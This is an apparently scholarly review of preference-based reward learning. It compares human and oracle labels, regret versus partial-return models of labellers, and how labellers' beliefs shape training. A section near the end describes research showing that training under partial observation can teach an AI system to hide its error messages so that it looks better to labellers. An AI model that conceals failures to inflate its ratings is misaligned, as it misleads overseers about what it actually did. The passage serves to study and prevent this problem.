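In experiments with simulated robots, labels from people usually train a system about as well as labels computed from the benchmark's own reward function (the reference reward), or somewhat worse. The individual labels differ more than the training results do. In the most careful comparison, the two kinds of label differed on between a quarter and two fifths of the first pairs judged. It is often hard to tell which label was wrong, because the reference reward is a formula that a researcher wrote, and it can miss things any viewer would notice, such as a robot lying on its back. Experiments with language models have no such formula, so researchers replace people with other models, whose errors are harder to detect.

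### Early results on robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues compared 700 human labels per robot task with labels from an oracle, which always picks the clip with the higher reference reward. Depending on the task, human labels were between half as useful as oracle labels and equally useful. On Atari games, 5,500 human labels usually did as well as the same number of oracle labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 oracle labels. The researchers suggested three possible reasons: mistakes, inconsistency between contractors, and an uneven pace of work that concentrated the labels on a narrow range of situations. The uneven pace is unrelated to the labellers' judgement. On Qbert, the system trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing to watch.

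Human labellers did better than the oracle on a four-legged robot called Ant. Their instructions were to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, and this helped it learn. The reference reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful. In the racing game Enduro, labellers tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, and the resulting system beat one trained on the game's own score.

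This evidence is limited. Each human result comes from a single run, whereas the oracle results are averages of three or five runs. One of the researchers also labelled two of the robot tasks. Before the comparison, Christiano and colleagues had removed a penalty for large torques from the robot rewards used as the reference, because a viewer cannot see torque in a video. If they had left it in, people would have disagreed with the reference more often without making more mistakes.

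### Fifty people for every pair

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger comparison in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* They trained a simulated two-legged walker to stand, walk or run, using labels from either humans or an oracle. Training lasted 500,000 steps, and the labels came in ten rounds, from step 10,000 to step 190,000.

In each round, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs of clips. They could prefer either clip, call them equally good or say that they could not tell, and the majority answer became the label. The researchers discarded pairs on which "cannot tell" won, at most 27 in any round, and used 100 of the rest, for a total of 1,000 labelled pairs. Altogether, 2,033 people in 46 countries took part. The results are averages over ten runs. Each run with human labels used a different random selection from the same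 pool, so the spread between runs does not show how much labels from a different group of people would have changed the results.

The table shows each system's return under the reference reward as a fraction of the return of a system trained directly on that reward for the same number of steps.

| Stage of training | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one round of labels | Human | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
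| | Simulated | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Average up to the last round | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Simulated | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Average after the last round | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Simulated | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Human labels did better than the oracle's on all three tasks after the first round. Over the whole labelling period, the two performed almost equally, and the oracle's advantage appeared only afterwards. It was large for standing and modest for walking and running.

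The first round gives the cleanest comparison because the walker had not yet learned anything about its task, so people and the oracle judged the same clips of mostly unstructured movement. The majority human label matched the oracle's on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. Training on the human labels still produced a slightly better runner than training on the oracle's, so the low match for running did not mean that the labels were poor.

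Part of the mismatch comes from ties. The crowd called some pairs equal, but the oracle never did, so every tie counted as a mismatch. If a fifth of the crowd's labels for running had been ties, the match on the remaining pairs would have been 58/80, or 73%. Metcalf and colleagues think that ties also explain why the human labels worked better at this stage. If two clips of a flailing robot earn 3.1 and 3.0 points, the oracle labels the first as better, and the log loss keeps falling as the reward model moves their scores further apart. With a tie, the loss is lowest when the scores are equal, which better reflects the small difference in points. The B-Pref results for ties on the four-legged walker were consistent with this explanation.

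### Why the gap opened late

Metcalf and colleagues attribute the later gap to people finding the clips harder to judge once the walker is close to doing what they want. An oracle adds up rewards, so it separates two good clips as reliably as a good one and a bad one. If a person picks the better clip with probability σ(0.2Δ), where Δ is the difference in reward, they are right 88% of the time when the difference is 10 points, but only 55% of the time when it is 1 point. A majority of 50 such people would almost never be wrong about the larger difference, but on the smaller one they would be right about 72% of the time and tied about 9% of the time. This weakness does little harm early in training, when there are large differences to learn from, but later only small differences remain.

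Another possible cause is that the labels stopped at 190,000 steps, while the walker went on training for another 310,000. If the reward model overrated some behaviour that the labellers had never seen, there were no later labels to correct it. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting all the labels at the start of training could do serious damage even with oracle labels. Their system for playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Metcalf and colleagues did not continue the labelling, so their experiment cannot separate the two causes.

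Their own data on agreement also complicates the first explanation. Labellers agreed with each other more over time, but they should have agreed less if they were increasingly unable to tell the clips apart. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. By the eighth round, labellers agreed strongly on most of the pairs for standing, the task on which human labels later did worst. Towards the end, their match with the oracle rose slightly for standing and running, and dropped only for walking.

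If labellers agree with each other but their labels train an agent that stands poorly by the benchmark's measure, they may share a standard that differs from the reference. They may also have agreed on the easy pairs and provided little useful information about the hard ones. Metcalf and colleagues tested the first round's labels by training reward models on the 100 pairs with the most agreement, 100 random pairs, and the 100 pairs with the least agreement.

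| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

For standing and walking, random pairs clearly worked better than the pairs labellers agreed on most. Pairs that everyone agrees on have more reliable labels, but keeping only those pairs removes the close comparisons and most of the ties. It also changes the mix of pairs, which can affect the learned ranking when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong.

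The finished walkers give a different reason to doubt the reference. The one trained on human labels ran instead of walking, with both feet off the ground at once. Metcalf and colleagues took the instructions for this task from Christiano and colleagues, who told labellers to look first at whether the robot's centre moved to the right, and then at how high it was. The instructions did not mention gait, and the reference reward for walking is also based largely on forward speed. Labellers could therefore follow the instructions perfectly and agree completely with the reference without teaching the robot to walk.

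### How the choice of labeller changes the best method

Simulated labels can be useful even if they differ from people's, as long as they identify the same methods as best. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) offers a test of this. The researchers drew three-second clips at random from existing recordings of simulated robots and judged between 100 and 1,000 pairs per task themselves. They also used an oracle to produce labels from the reference reward.

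They fitted three kinds of reward model to each set of labels. The standard kind scores each moment separately and adds up the scores. The second also takes into account what happened earlier in the clip. The third, their own Preference Transformer, does this too and learns to give some moments more weight than others. The table shows the resulting systems' benchmark scores. For the robot arm, the score is the percentage of successful attempts. For the other tasks, a score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an expert.

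| Tasks | Labels | Standard | With memory | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze navigation | Simulated | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| | Human | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopping and walking | Simulated | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
| | Human | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | Simulated | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |
| | Human | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

On the hopping and walking tasks, simulated labels favoured the model with memory, but human labels favoured the Preference Transformer. When human labels replaced simulated ones, the standard model lost 17 points and the Preference Transformer gained nearly 4. A researcher who tested only on simulated labels could therefore have chosen the wrong method. This evidence is only suggestive, because scores on one of the hopping datasets had standard deviations of 24 to 38 points between runs.

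Kim and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement between the two sets of labels to the oracle. In one pair of clips from the maze, the oracle's label favoured the clip in which the robot was closer to the goal, even though the robot had flipped onto its back. The human labeller preferred the other clip. In a pair from the walking task, the oracle's label did not account for a fall. These are probably not human errors, because a robot on its back is unlikely to get any further.

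However, the labellers' instructions required some of these choices. Labellers had to give lower priority to a robot that had fallen or was heading the wrong way, even if it was closer to the goal. The labels therefore show what happens when experts apply a fuller description of the task than the reference contains. They are weaker evidence about ordinary labellers, whose feedback Kim and colleagues expected to be noisier.

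Human labels do not always give worse results than oracle labels, even on the same tasks. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reused some of these human labels and collected others under the same rules. Two of the three methods tested did about equally well with human and oracle labels, but the third did much worse with oracle labels. An, Lee and colleagues concluded, as Kim and colleagues had, that the two kinds of label are not interchangeable. They also left out the maze tasks because of what they called a crucial bug in the environment, so the maze results in the table deserve some caution.

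Most simulations also leave out the differences between labellers. In the user study by Kharyal and colleagues, people rated the behaviour of robots on two tasks instead of comparing clips. The new method outperformed an older one, but the results varied substantially between participants. The researchers also allowed the rating scale to change during training, because people revise their standards as they see better behaviour. Comparisons avoid some of this problem because the labeller judges both clips by the same standard, while an oracle avoids it completely because its standard never changes.

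### Labels that contradict the reference more often than not

Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, checked human labels released by Kim and colleagues against the reference reward for a task in which a simulated robot hand has to turn a pen to a target position. The reward contradicted 60% of the labels in the dataset of human demonstrations and 55% in the dataset of recordings by a program trained to imitate people. Yang and colleagues describe the labels as exceptionally noisy.

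Random error cannot explain a true contradiction rate above 50%. A labeller who usually picks the clip with the higher reward but sometimes slips has a rate below 50%, and one who picks at random has a rate of 50%. A higher rate requires a labeller whose standard conflicts with the reference reward on many pairs. Such labels would still contain useful information about the reward, because reversing every label in a set that is 60% wrong makes it 60% right.

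The true contradiction rates may not be above one half. The human dataset for the pen contains only 100 pairs, and 100 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 about 6% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 55 to 45 about 37% of the time. The 55% figure on its own is therefore no evidence of systematic disagreement. If both datasets have 100 pairs, they contain 115 contradictions out of 200 in total. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time, so the combined result is weak evidence of systematic disagreement.

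Ties could remove even this. Kim and colleagues let labellers call two clips equal. If t is the share of pairs on which the labeller declared a tie, and each of these counts as a contradiction, the rate among the remaining pairs is

(0.60 − t)/(1 − t).

This falls to 50% when t is 0.20, or 0.10 for the second dataset. The same arithmetic applies when the reference itself has no preference, which may be common here because the pen task has sparse rewards and two clips can both earn nothing. Yang and colleagues define the figure as the fraction of preferences that contradict the reward, which doesn't specify how to count ties. In another experiment, they added artificial noise that could either reverse a preference or turn it into a tie. If they defined noise the same way for the human labels, the 60% includes ties.

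The choice of pairs matters less. Kim and colleagues selected pairs at random rather than picking difficult ones, but people's demonstrations are often similar in quality, so many pairs may have been close. Close pairs push the contradiction rate towards 50%, but not past it. The starting point of each clip could matter more. A clip that begins with the pen already in position can earn reward throughout, while one that shows a skilful turn may earn little until the end. Someone judging skill would often prefer the second clip. Labellers who judged this way would disagree with the reward systematically without making errors, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

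The systems trained on these labels scored well by the reference reward, though they should have scored badly if the labels really reversed the reference on most pairs. An and colleagues' method scored 76.3 on the first dataset and 75.1 on the second, and Yang and colleagues' own method scored 70.2 and 89.0 with the human labels. Two standard methods trained on the reference reward itself scored between 42 and 54.

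These scores do not prove that the labels are good, because a system trained on recordings of mostly competent behaviour can do well even if its reward function is wrong. The training penalises behaviour that the recordings don't contain, so the system stays close to the recorded behaviour. Researchers call this the survival instinct of offline reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues avoided the collection that includes the pen data for their main experiments for this reason. Another method, LiRE, scored only 4.5 and 14.4 with the same labels, which they attribute to its need for clips that appear in several comparisons.

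Yang and colleagues suggest that label quality limits their method on the pen task. In support, they reversed or blurred a growing share of simulated labels for a four-legged robot, and every method tested performed worse as the share approached one half. This shows that random noise is harmful, but not that the pen labels contain it, because the experiment assumes that the reference is right and that every departure from it is an accident. They could have checked for random noise by asking several people to judge the same pen clips. Random errors would differ from person to person and largely cancel in a majority vote, while the effect of a standard the labellers shared would remain.

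### Stand-ins for people in language-model research

Researchers who study reward models for chatbots cannot build an oracle in the same way, since nobody has a formula for a good reply, so they use two kinds of stand-in. A simulated annotator is a language model that picks the better of two replies. A "gold" reward model is an existing reward model whose scores the researchers treat as the truth. They use it to label the training pairs, train a second reward model on those labels, and then evaluate the result with the gold model. Sun and colleagues used a gold model to produce the labels for their large experiment, and Pukdee and colleagues used one to relabel their test set.

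A gold reward model is more realistic than a robot benchmark in that its scores depend on the text in ways no simple formula captures. A smaller model may be unable to reproduce those scores, so the reward class may be too narrow, a problem that simple benchmark rewards mostly rule out.

In other respects, a gold model is as artificial as the oracle. It gives each reply to a prompt a single score, so the labels follow a consistent order. If researchers add random errors that become rarer as the score gap grows, the labels still satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. A gold model therefore cannot produce a cycle, or a split in which 55% of people rank a reply first and the other 45% rank it last. An experiment with such labels can test whether a method works despite noise or limited data, but not whether it works when people really disagree.

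These experiments also cannot reveal the gold model's own mistakes. If the gold model overrates long replies, the experiment counts long replies as better, so a second model scores higher for learning the same bias than for avoiding it. In robot experiments, a viewer can at least watch the clip and see a fall that the reference reward did not penalise.

Simulated annotators may not follow a consistent order, and those that Jahan and colleagues tested sometimes produced cycles. But inconsistency within one judge is a poor substitute for differences between people. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ABC-Align* that simulated annotators also have systematic biases, such as a preference for wordy replies and for replies that flatter or agree with the user. Collecting more labels from the same annotator does not remove these biases.

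A direct check requires people to judge the final systems. An and colleagues did this on a small scale when they trained a language model with two methods. Their own method had an average reward of 4.52 from the reward model and a win rate of 69.7% in human evaluation, compared with 4.34 and 66.7% for the standard method. The order is the same on both measures, which is encouraging, but this is a single pair of methods, and reliably distinguishing win rates three points apart would take about 1,900 human judgements per method.

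Frankel and colleagues instead ask how much weight simulated labels should get when some human labels are available. At each training step, labels determine the direction in which the model's parameters move. Let B be the size of the average difference between the direction given by simulated labels and the one given by human labels. Let S be the random variation in a single human-labelled example that the simulated label does not help to predict. With n human-labelled examples per step and a practically unlimited number of simulated ones, the best weight on the human labels is

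a = B² / (B² + S/n).

The formula balances the fixed bias of simulated labels against the noise that comes from having few human labels. If B is 0.1 and S is 1, the best weight on the human labels is only 0.09 with 10 of them per step, 0.5 with 100, and 0.91 with 1,000. Biased simulated labels are thus worth using when human labels are very scarce, but become less useful as human labels accumulate. In a test with an artificial bias, an intermediate weight produced the most accurate reward model. When the simulated labels had no bias, relying almost entirely on them worked best.

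The largest preference experiment in *ABC-Align* trained a three-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, whose AI-written labels cannot show agreement with people.

B depends on the size of the score gaps as well as on whether the order is right. Suppose a simulated annotator has the same preferences as people but reverses 10% of its answers at random. The fitted score gaps become smaller, so B is above zero, but the order stays correct if all pairs are equally common. A second annotator that agrees with people on everything except a small group of near-ties could have a lower B and still rank those replies wrongly. The second annotator could be the worse choice for a developer who wants the best of many good replies.

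## What people judge, and whether they can be trained to fit the model

The usual way to fit a reward model to clips assumes that people compare the total reward in each clip. Human data better fits the assumption that people judge how good the decisions were. Researchers can change the formula or change how people answer. Both have worked to some extent in small experiments, but people who followed the assumed formula more closely did not always produce a better reward function. Labellers can also be wrong about what an AI system did or what it is capable of, and a formula that ignores this can train the system to make its behaviour look better than it is.

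### Outcomes and decisions

On the partial-return account, the Bradley–Terry formula applies to the clips' total rewards, R₁ and R₂:

P(clip 1 over clip 2) = σ(R₁ − R₂).

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people compare regret instead. The regret of a clip is how much worse its decisions were than the best available ones. Let V(s) be the most reward that anyone could still collect from situation s onwards. If every action has a predictable result, then

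regret = V(start) − (R + V(end)),

P(clip 1 over clip 2) = σ(regret₂ − regret₁).

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point for each step. In two clips, it starts five steps from the goal. It moves three steps closer in one and three steps further away in the other.

| | Three steps closer | Three steps further away |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the start | 5 | 5 |
| Partial return | −3 | −3 |
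| Value at the end | 8 | 2 |
| Regret | 0 | 6 |

The partial returns are equal, so the partial-return formula predicts an even split. The regret formula predicts a probability of σ(6), or 99.8%, that people choose the clip that approaches the goal.

Under this definition of regret, a good decision would count as a poor one if bad luck led to a bad outcome. The general version therefore compares the expected result of each action with that of the best action. Buying a lottery ticket then counts as a poor decision even in a clip where the ticket wins and the partial return is high.

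The two formulas make the same prediction when results are predictable and both clips start in the same situation and run to the end of the task. The starting values then cancel, and no reward is left to collect. Comparing two finished replies to one prompt is close to this case, so the choice of formula matters more for clips cut from longer tasks.

### Which account fits people better

Knox and colleagues tested the two formulas on a delivery game in which a van moves around a ten-by-ten grid. The van gained 50 points for reaching the destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost 1 or 2 for each ordinary move, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The researchers taught participants these values as sums of money, then asked each to compare 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

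The average log loss was 0.57 for the regret formula and 0.62 for the partial-return formula, compared with 0.69 for always predicting an even split. The regret formula clearly fits better, but neither formula predicts individual answers well. A loss of 0.57 corresponds to assigning a probability of about 57% to the answer people chose. Some of this loss is unavoidable because participants could also answer "same", and each such answer has a loss of at least 0.69.

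A more direct test held the difference in partial return between the two clips constant. People tended to prefer the clip that did more to improve the van's prospects, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. So they were considering more than the rewards inside the clip, as the regret account predicts.

The researchers then learned reward functions from these answers. With about 180 or more answers, both formulas always led to near-optimal driving, though regret usually did slightly better. With about 18 to 90 answers, regret led to near-optimal driving more often. These results include a second batch of answers that the researchers collected purely to help partial return. Without that batch, driving based on the partial-return formula was worse than random.

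### Why partial returns can hide the goal

The extra data was needed because comparing partial returns can leave out essential information. In the earlier example, every three-step clip that stops short of the goal has a return of −3. A labeller who followed the partial-return formula without error would rate any two such clips as equal, so the answers would not show where the goal is.

Clips that reach the goal help, but if all clips have the same length, comparisons still cannot determine the reward for an ordinary step. Adding 2 points to every step raises each clip's total by the same amount, so no comparison changes. But the reward for an ordinary step changes from −1 to 1, and a robot trained on this reward would avoid the goal to keep walking. Clips of different lengths can distinguish the two rewards. A two-step clip that ends at the goal has a return of 8, and a three-step clip away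 from the goal has a return of −3, so the gap is 11. Adding c to every step changes this gap to 11 − c.

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers based on regret are always enough to identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. A clip has zero regret only if every action in it is among the best available, so the top-ranked clips show which actions are best. The proof assumes that labellers judge regret correctly and that the learner uses the regret formula.

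*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the developer fits a model that assumes they judge by partial return. Regret is a sum of penalties, one for each action, so the partial-return formula can fit their judgments perfectly, but it learns the penalties instead of the rewards. In the example, a step towards the goal scores 0 and a step away scores −2.

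This mistake can be harmless, because the penalties over a complete attempt at the task add up to the true total reward minus V(start), so they correctly rank all attempts from the same starting point. But comparing equal-length clips again leaves a constant undetermined. If the fitted scores were 2 and 0 instead of 0 and −2, a robot could collect points forever by stepping back and forth.

### Changing how people answer

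In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's preferences fit a given formula, rather than look for one that fits better. They used the same delivery game and tested three interventions, each with one group steered towards partial return, one towards regret and a control group.

The first intervention displayed each clip's partial return or regret next to the clip, without telling people to use it. This shows whether people can be influenced, but a developer could not display these numbers in practice, because they come from the reward function the developer is trying to learn.

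In the second experiment, people were trained to calculate one of the two quantities, practiced on pairs with feedback, and were told which considerations to ignore. In a follow-up experiment, people received the same training and then gave answers in a new game about a spaceship, with different rewards.

The third changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" The partial-return group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and the regret group saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

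The table shows how often people's answers matched those of a labeller who applied the target formula without error. In each cell, the control group comes first and the steered group second.

| Intervention | People per group | Match with partial return | Match with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
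| Training, then a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

In every experiment, the control group's answers matched regret more often than partial return, which supports the earlier finding. This also helps explain why steering people towards partial return usually had the larger effect, since fewer answers matched partial return to begin with.

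Training people to use regret had no effect on their answers in the new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, because this group found it harder to concentrate and rated their ability to calculate regret at 4.6 out of 7, while the partial-return group rated their ability to calculate partial return at 6.0. Another follow-up tested two questions in a game where the van could enter tunnels that sent it to random places. Neither question moved answers significantly towards the formula it was meant to promote, and one moved them towards a different one.

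The sizes of these effects are uncertain. In the experiment that displayed the quantities, the groups judged different pairs. Pairs in which one clip ended early made up at least 46% of the partial-return group's answers and 41% of the regret group's, while the corresponding batch made up 21% of the control group's answers, so some of the improvement may come from the choice of pairs. The other experiments used the same pairs for each group but had very few participants. The statistical tests also treated each answer as independent, although one person's answers are likely to resemble each other.

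The researchers excluded many people for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention, including 33 of the 60 in the question experiment. In the training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from both the control group and the partial-return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. Learning to calculate regret may have taught people the game itself, which would also have made their answers more accurate.

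### Better agreement, worse reward

Closer agreement with the formula usually led to a better reward function. Displaying the quantities, changing the question and training people before the new game each made near-optimal behaviour more common for both target formulas. Training people to use regret in the original game also made it more common.

Training people to use partial return in the original game was the exception. Their answers matched the formula much better than the control group's, but the reward functions learned from those answers performed comparatively poorly. The paper's conclusion that all the training improved the learned reward conflicts with its table of results.

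Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the failure to the missing constant. They had generated most clips by choosing actions at random, and one clip ended early in only 72 of the 500 pairs. To test their explanation, they added 50 artificial pairs in which one clip reached the destination early, and labelled them according to the true reward. The partial-return formula then led to near-optimal behaviour more often with every group's answers. This supports the explanation, although correct labels on 50 informative pairs would probably have helped even if it were wrong.

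Training with the partial-return formula also produced good reward functions from the answers of people trained to use regret. This mismatched combination did better than the matched one, perhaps because the algorithm learned penalties for bad actions, as in the earlier example. Even an answer that fits the formula perfectly can provide little information about the goal, so developers also need to choose clips that reveal it.

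The results on learned rewards are less certain than those on agreement. The researchers repeatedly split each group's answers into training sets, which does not show how much the results would vary with other people. In the new game, the reward functions improved after regret training even though the answers matched regret no better than before, so closer agreement cannot explain the improvement.

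### What labellers expect of the agent

The regret formula assumes that the agent being trained will act as well as possible after the clip ends, but people may expect it to make mistakes. For example, even if a cliff road is the best route for a perfect driver, a labeller who expects the car to swerve would prefer a longer route inland.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, put this expectation into the formula. Let A(s, a) be the reward that the labeller expects the agent to gain or lose by taking action a in situation s, compared with acting as the labeller expects it to act. If S₁ and S₂ are the sums of A over the actions in each clip, then

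P(clip 1 over clip 2) = σ(α(S₁ − S₂)),

where α measures how consistently the labeller chooses. If the labeller expects perfect behaviour, this is the regret formula.

Labellers who misjudge an agent's ability can give harmful answers. Suppose a safe action earns nothing, while a risky one ends with the agent either winning or losing the same amount. A labeller should prefer the risky action only if the agent will win more than half the time. A labeller who overrates the agent will teach it to take risks it cannot handle, while underrating it will teach it to miss opportunities.

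Dandekar and colleagues limit the damage that one such mistake can do. They compare the labeller's beliefs with ideal ones, which are those that would lead to the best policy obtainable from the given set of pairs. If the labeller misjudges the value of one action in one situation by δ, the trained policy loses at most

δ/(1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor. The mistake costs at most δ each time the agent is in that situation, and the discounted number of visits is at most 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, misjudging an action by 1 point could therefore cost up to 100 points, but the loss is much smaller if the agent rarely encounters the situation.

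The proof assumes single-step clips, error-free answers, and a policy that follows every preference and stores a separate choice for each situation. When a labeller makes several mistakes, the researchers replace δ with the largest one. This works if each mistake concerns a different situation. But if a labeller overrates one action and underrates its alternative, the loss can be twice as large.

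They also ran a simulation in a seven-by-seven grid with cliffs, where the agent moved at random 0%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. Each simulated labeller assumed one of these rates. Labellers who assumed the correct rate produced the best results at 0%, 30% and 50%. At 10%, labellers who assumed no random moves did better, with an average return of 3.11, compared with 1.47 for those who assumed the correct rate.

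### The driving-simulator experiment

To test whether such beliefs affect real people, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 participants for a study with a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car obey the rules and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving on the same route, but one was faster and left less room for error.

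The researchers removed inattentive participants and equalised the groups, leaving 46 people in each. Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more strongly than those who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If one person is picked at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

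The experiment shows that a short video can change people's answers, but it is less clear whether it did so by changing their beliefs about the car. Watching a crash might make anyone more cautious about driving in general. However, people who saw the crash also wrote less favourable comments when asked which skills the car still needed. The analysis used only answers given with extremely high confidence, and the videos may have affected which answers qualified. The researchers did not train a car on the answers, so the study does not show that more accurate beliefs would have produced better driving.

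### When labellers cannot see everything

Participants in the driving study could at least see what the car did. When an AI system works through long logs or browses the internet, a labeller may see only part of its behaviour. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, assume that labellers then estimate what happened and choose by the return they expect:

P(clip 1 over clip 2) = σ(β(E₁ − E₂)),

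where E₁ and E₂ are the expected returns given what the labeller saw, and β measures how consistently they choose. If a developer fits the usual formula to these answers, the reward model learns how good behaviour looks to the labeller, and training then maximises that.

One of their examples is a system that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a failure with a visible error is worth −5, a failure with a hidden error is worth −6, and not attempting the installation is worth 0. An empty log could mean either a hidden failure or no attempt. A labeller who thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure values the empty log at −0.6, so they prefer it to a visible error. The system learns to hide its failures even though the labeller would object if they knew. A labeller would prefer the visible error only if they thought a hidden failure was more than 83% likely.

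Lang and colleagues define two ways training can go wrong, both relative to a truly optimal policy. In deceptive inflation, the trained system looks better and labellers overrate it more. In overjustification, the system gives up real value so that labellers underrate it less, for example by filling a log with details the user does not want.

They prove that at least one of these must occur if what happened fully determines what labellers see, and if the trained policy, which looks best to labellers, looks better than the truly optimal policy but is worse. The gap between how good a policy looks and how good it is equals its average overrating minus its average underrating. This gap is larger for the trained policy than for the optimal one, so the trained policy must have more overrating, less underrating, or both.

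### Modelling what labellers believe

If the developer knows how labellers interpret what they see, the fitting procedure can account for this. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated versions of the installation task. The standard method never found the optimal policy, while the method with the correct model of beliefs found it in three cases. The researchers attributed one of these successes to luck, because the answers also fit reward functions that would have led to other policies.

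This ambiguity can remain even with unlimited data and a perfect model of the labeller's beliefs. If a successful installation looks the same whether or not error-hiding was switched on, comparisons reveal only the average value of the two possibilities, weighted by how likely the labeller thinks each one is. A reward function that greatly overvalues success with error-hiding can fit the answers perfectly if it undervalues success without error-hiding enough to compensate.

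Lang and colleagues prove that when the answers determine the returns, a small error in the model of beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns. This is more reassuring than the worst-case results for demonstrations, but the error in the returns can still be large if the labellers' beliefs barely distinguish some of the possibilities.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling a labeller's beliefs about a limited number of features, such as whether a program works, because listing beliefs about every possible sequence of events would be impractical. In their model, a behaviour's value is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the labeller values that feature. The labeller judges the behaviour using the same weights, but applies them to the features they believe are present.

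Suppose labellers value a program at 3 for working and 2 more for being tidy. They will then value a tidy program at 5 if they wrongly believe it works. If the developer knows about the mistaken belief, and other comparisons reveal the two values separately, the developer can work out that the program is worth 2. But if labellers believe that tidy programs always work and untidy ones never do, their answers reveal only the sum of the two values. The method therefore needs labellers' beliefs to vary enough to separate the features.

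Nobody has a complete list of the features people use when they judge, so Lang and Forré allow a substitute model if it can represent every return function and every pattern of feedback that the true model can. They suggest building one from the internal representations of large AI models. The proposal is theoretical, and they report no experiment with human labellers.

### Choosing between the two remedies

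For clips cut from longer tasks, changing the formula from partial return to regret has stronger support. Regret fits people's answers better than partial return does before any training, and it still does in the control groups of the later experiments. Regret may also explain some of the gap between human and simulated labels, because the usual simulated labeller compares partial returns.

Regret is harder to use because the learner has to recompute the best behaviour each time it adjusts the reward function. Knox and colleagues approximated this step with policies prepared in advance, in a small grid with a simple reward function. Contrastive preference learning, which Dandekar and colleagues used in their simulation, avoids the problem by learning a policy directly from the answers. Models of beliefs add another difficulty, because beliefs differ between people and the developer cannot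 observe them.

Changing the question takes almost no effort, but the effects so far are small and sometimes unintended. Training people has larger effects but takes longer, and training them to judge by regret did not carry over to a new game. Steering people towards partial return also moves them away from how they naturally judge clips and can make their answers less informative.

Giving labellers better information is easier to justify than giving them a formula. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling people about the agent's known limits and, between rounds of labelling, showing them recordings of its current behaviour. They warn that the recordings must be representative, because a developer could manipulate the answers by choosing which clips to show. For the installation task, this would mean showing labellers the hidden errors, which would remove the need to guess what they believed.

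### Whether trained answers are still people's own preferences

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues intend their interventions to change how people turn their values into answers, without changing the values themselves. Their experiments cannot test whether this happens, because participants were not using their own values. The researchers told them what every coin, step and sheep was worth.

The partial-return group was asked which path had the highest "score so far", and the regret group which had the highest "biggest possible final score". Neither group was asked which path it preferred. When asked how often they agreed that the path with the higher number was better, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always), the partial-return group averaged 4.2 and the regret group 6.3. Many people trained to use partial return evidently gave answers they did not fully endorse.

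Such answers can still reflect a person's values if the person decides how much each event in the clip is worth. But a labeller who wants the robot to reach the goal would have to call the two clips in the first example equal, although they clearly prefer one. What they want would affect their answers only when a clip shows the robot reaching the goal.

Whether this matters depends on which true ranking the developer wants to recover. If the developer wants the ranking of clips that people would give without instruction, training replaces it with a different one. But training could help to recover the ranking of complete behaviours that follows from people's underlying values, as long as people apply the formula correctly and the clips include the events they care about.

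Untrained people may not answer naturally either. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people changed their answers because they believed an AI system would learn from them. A better test, which none of these experiments ran, would let participants choose their own goals, train only some of them to use a formula, and then ask everyone to judge the behaviour learned from their own answers.

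## When the reward function cannot express the true order

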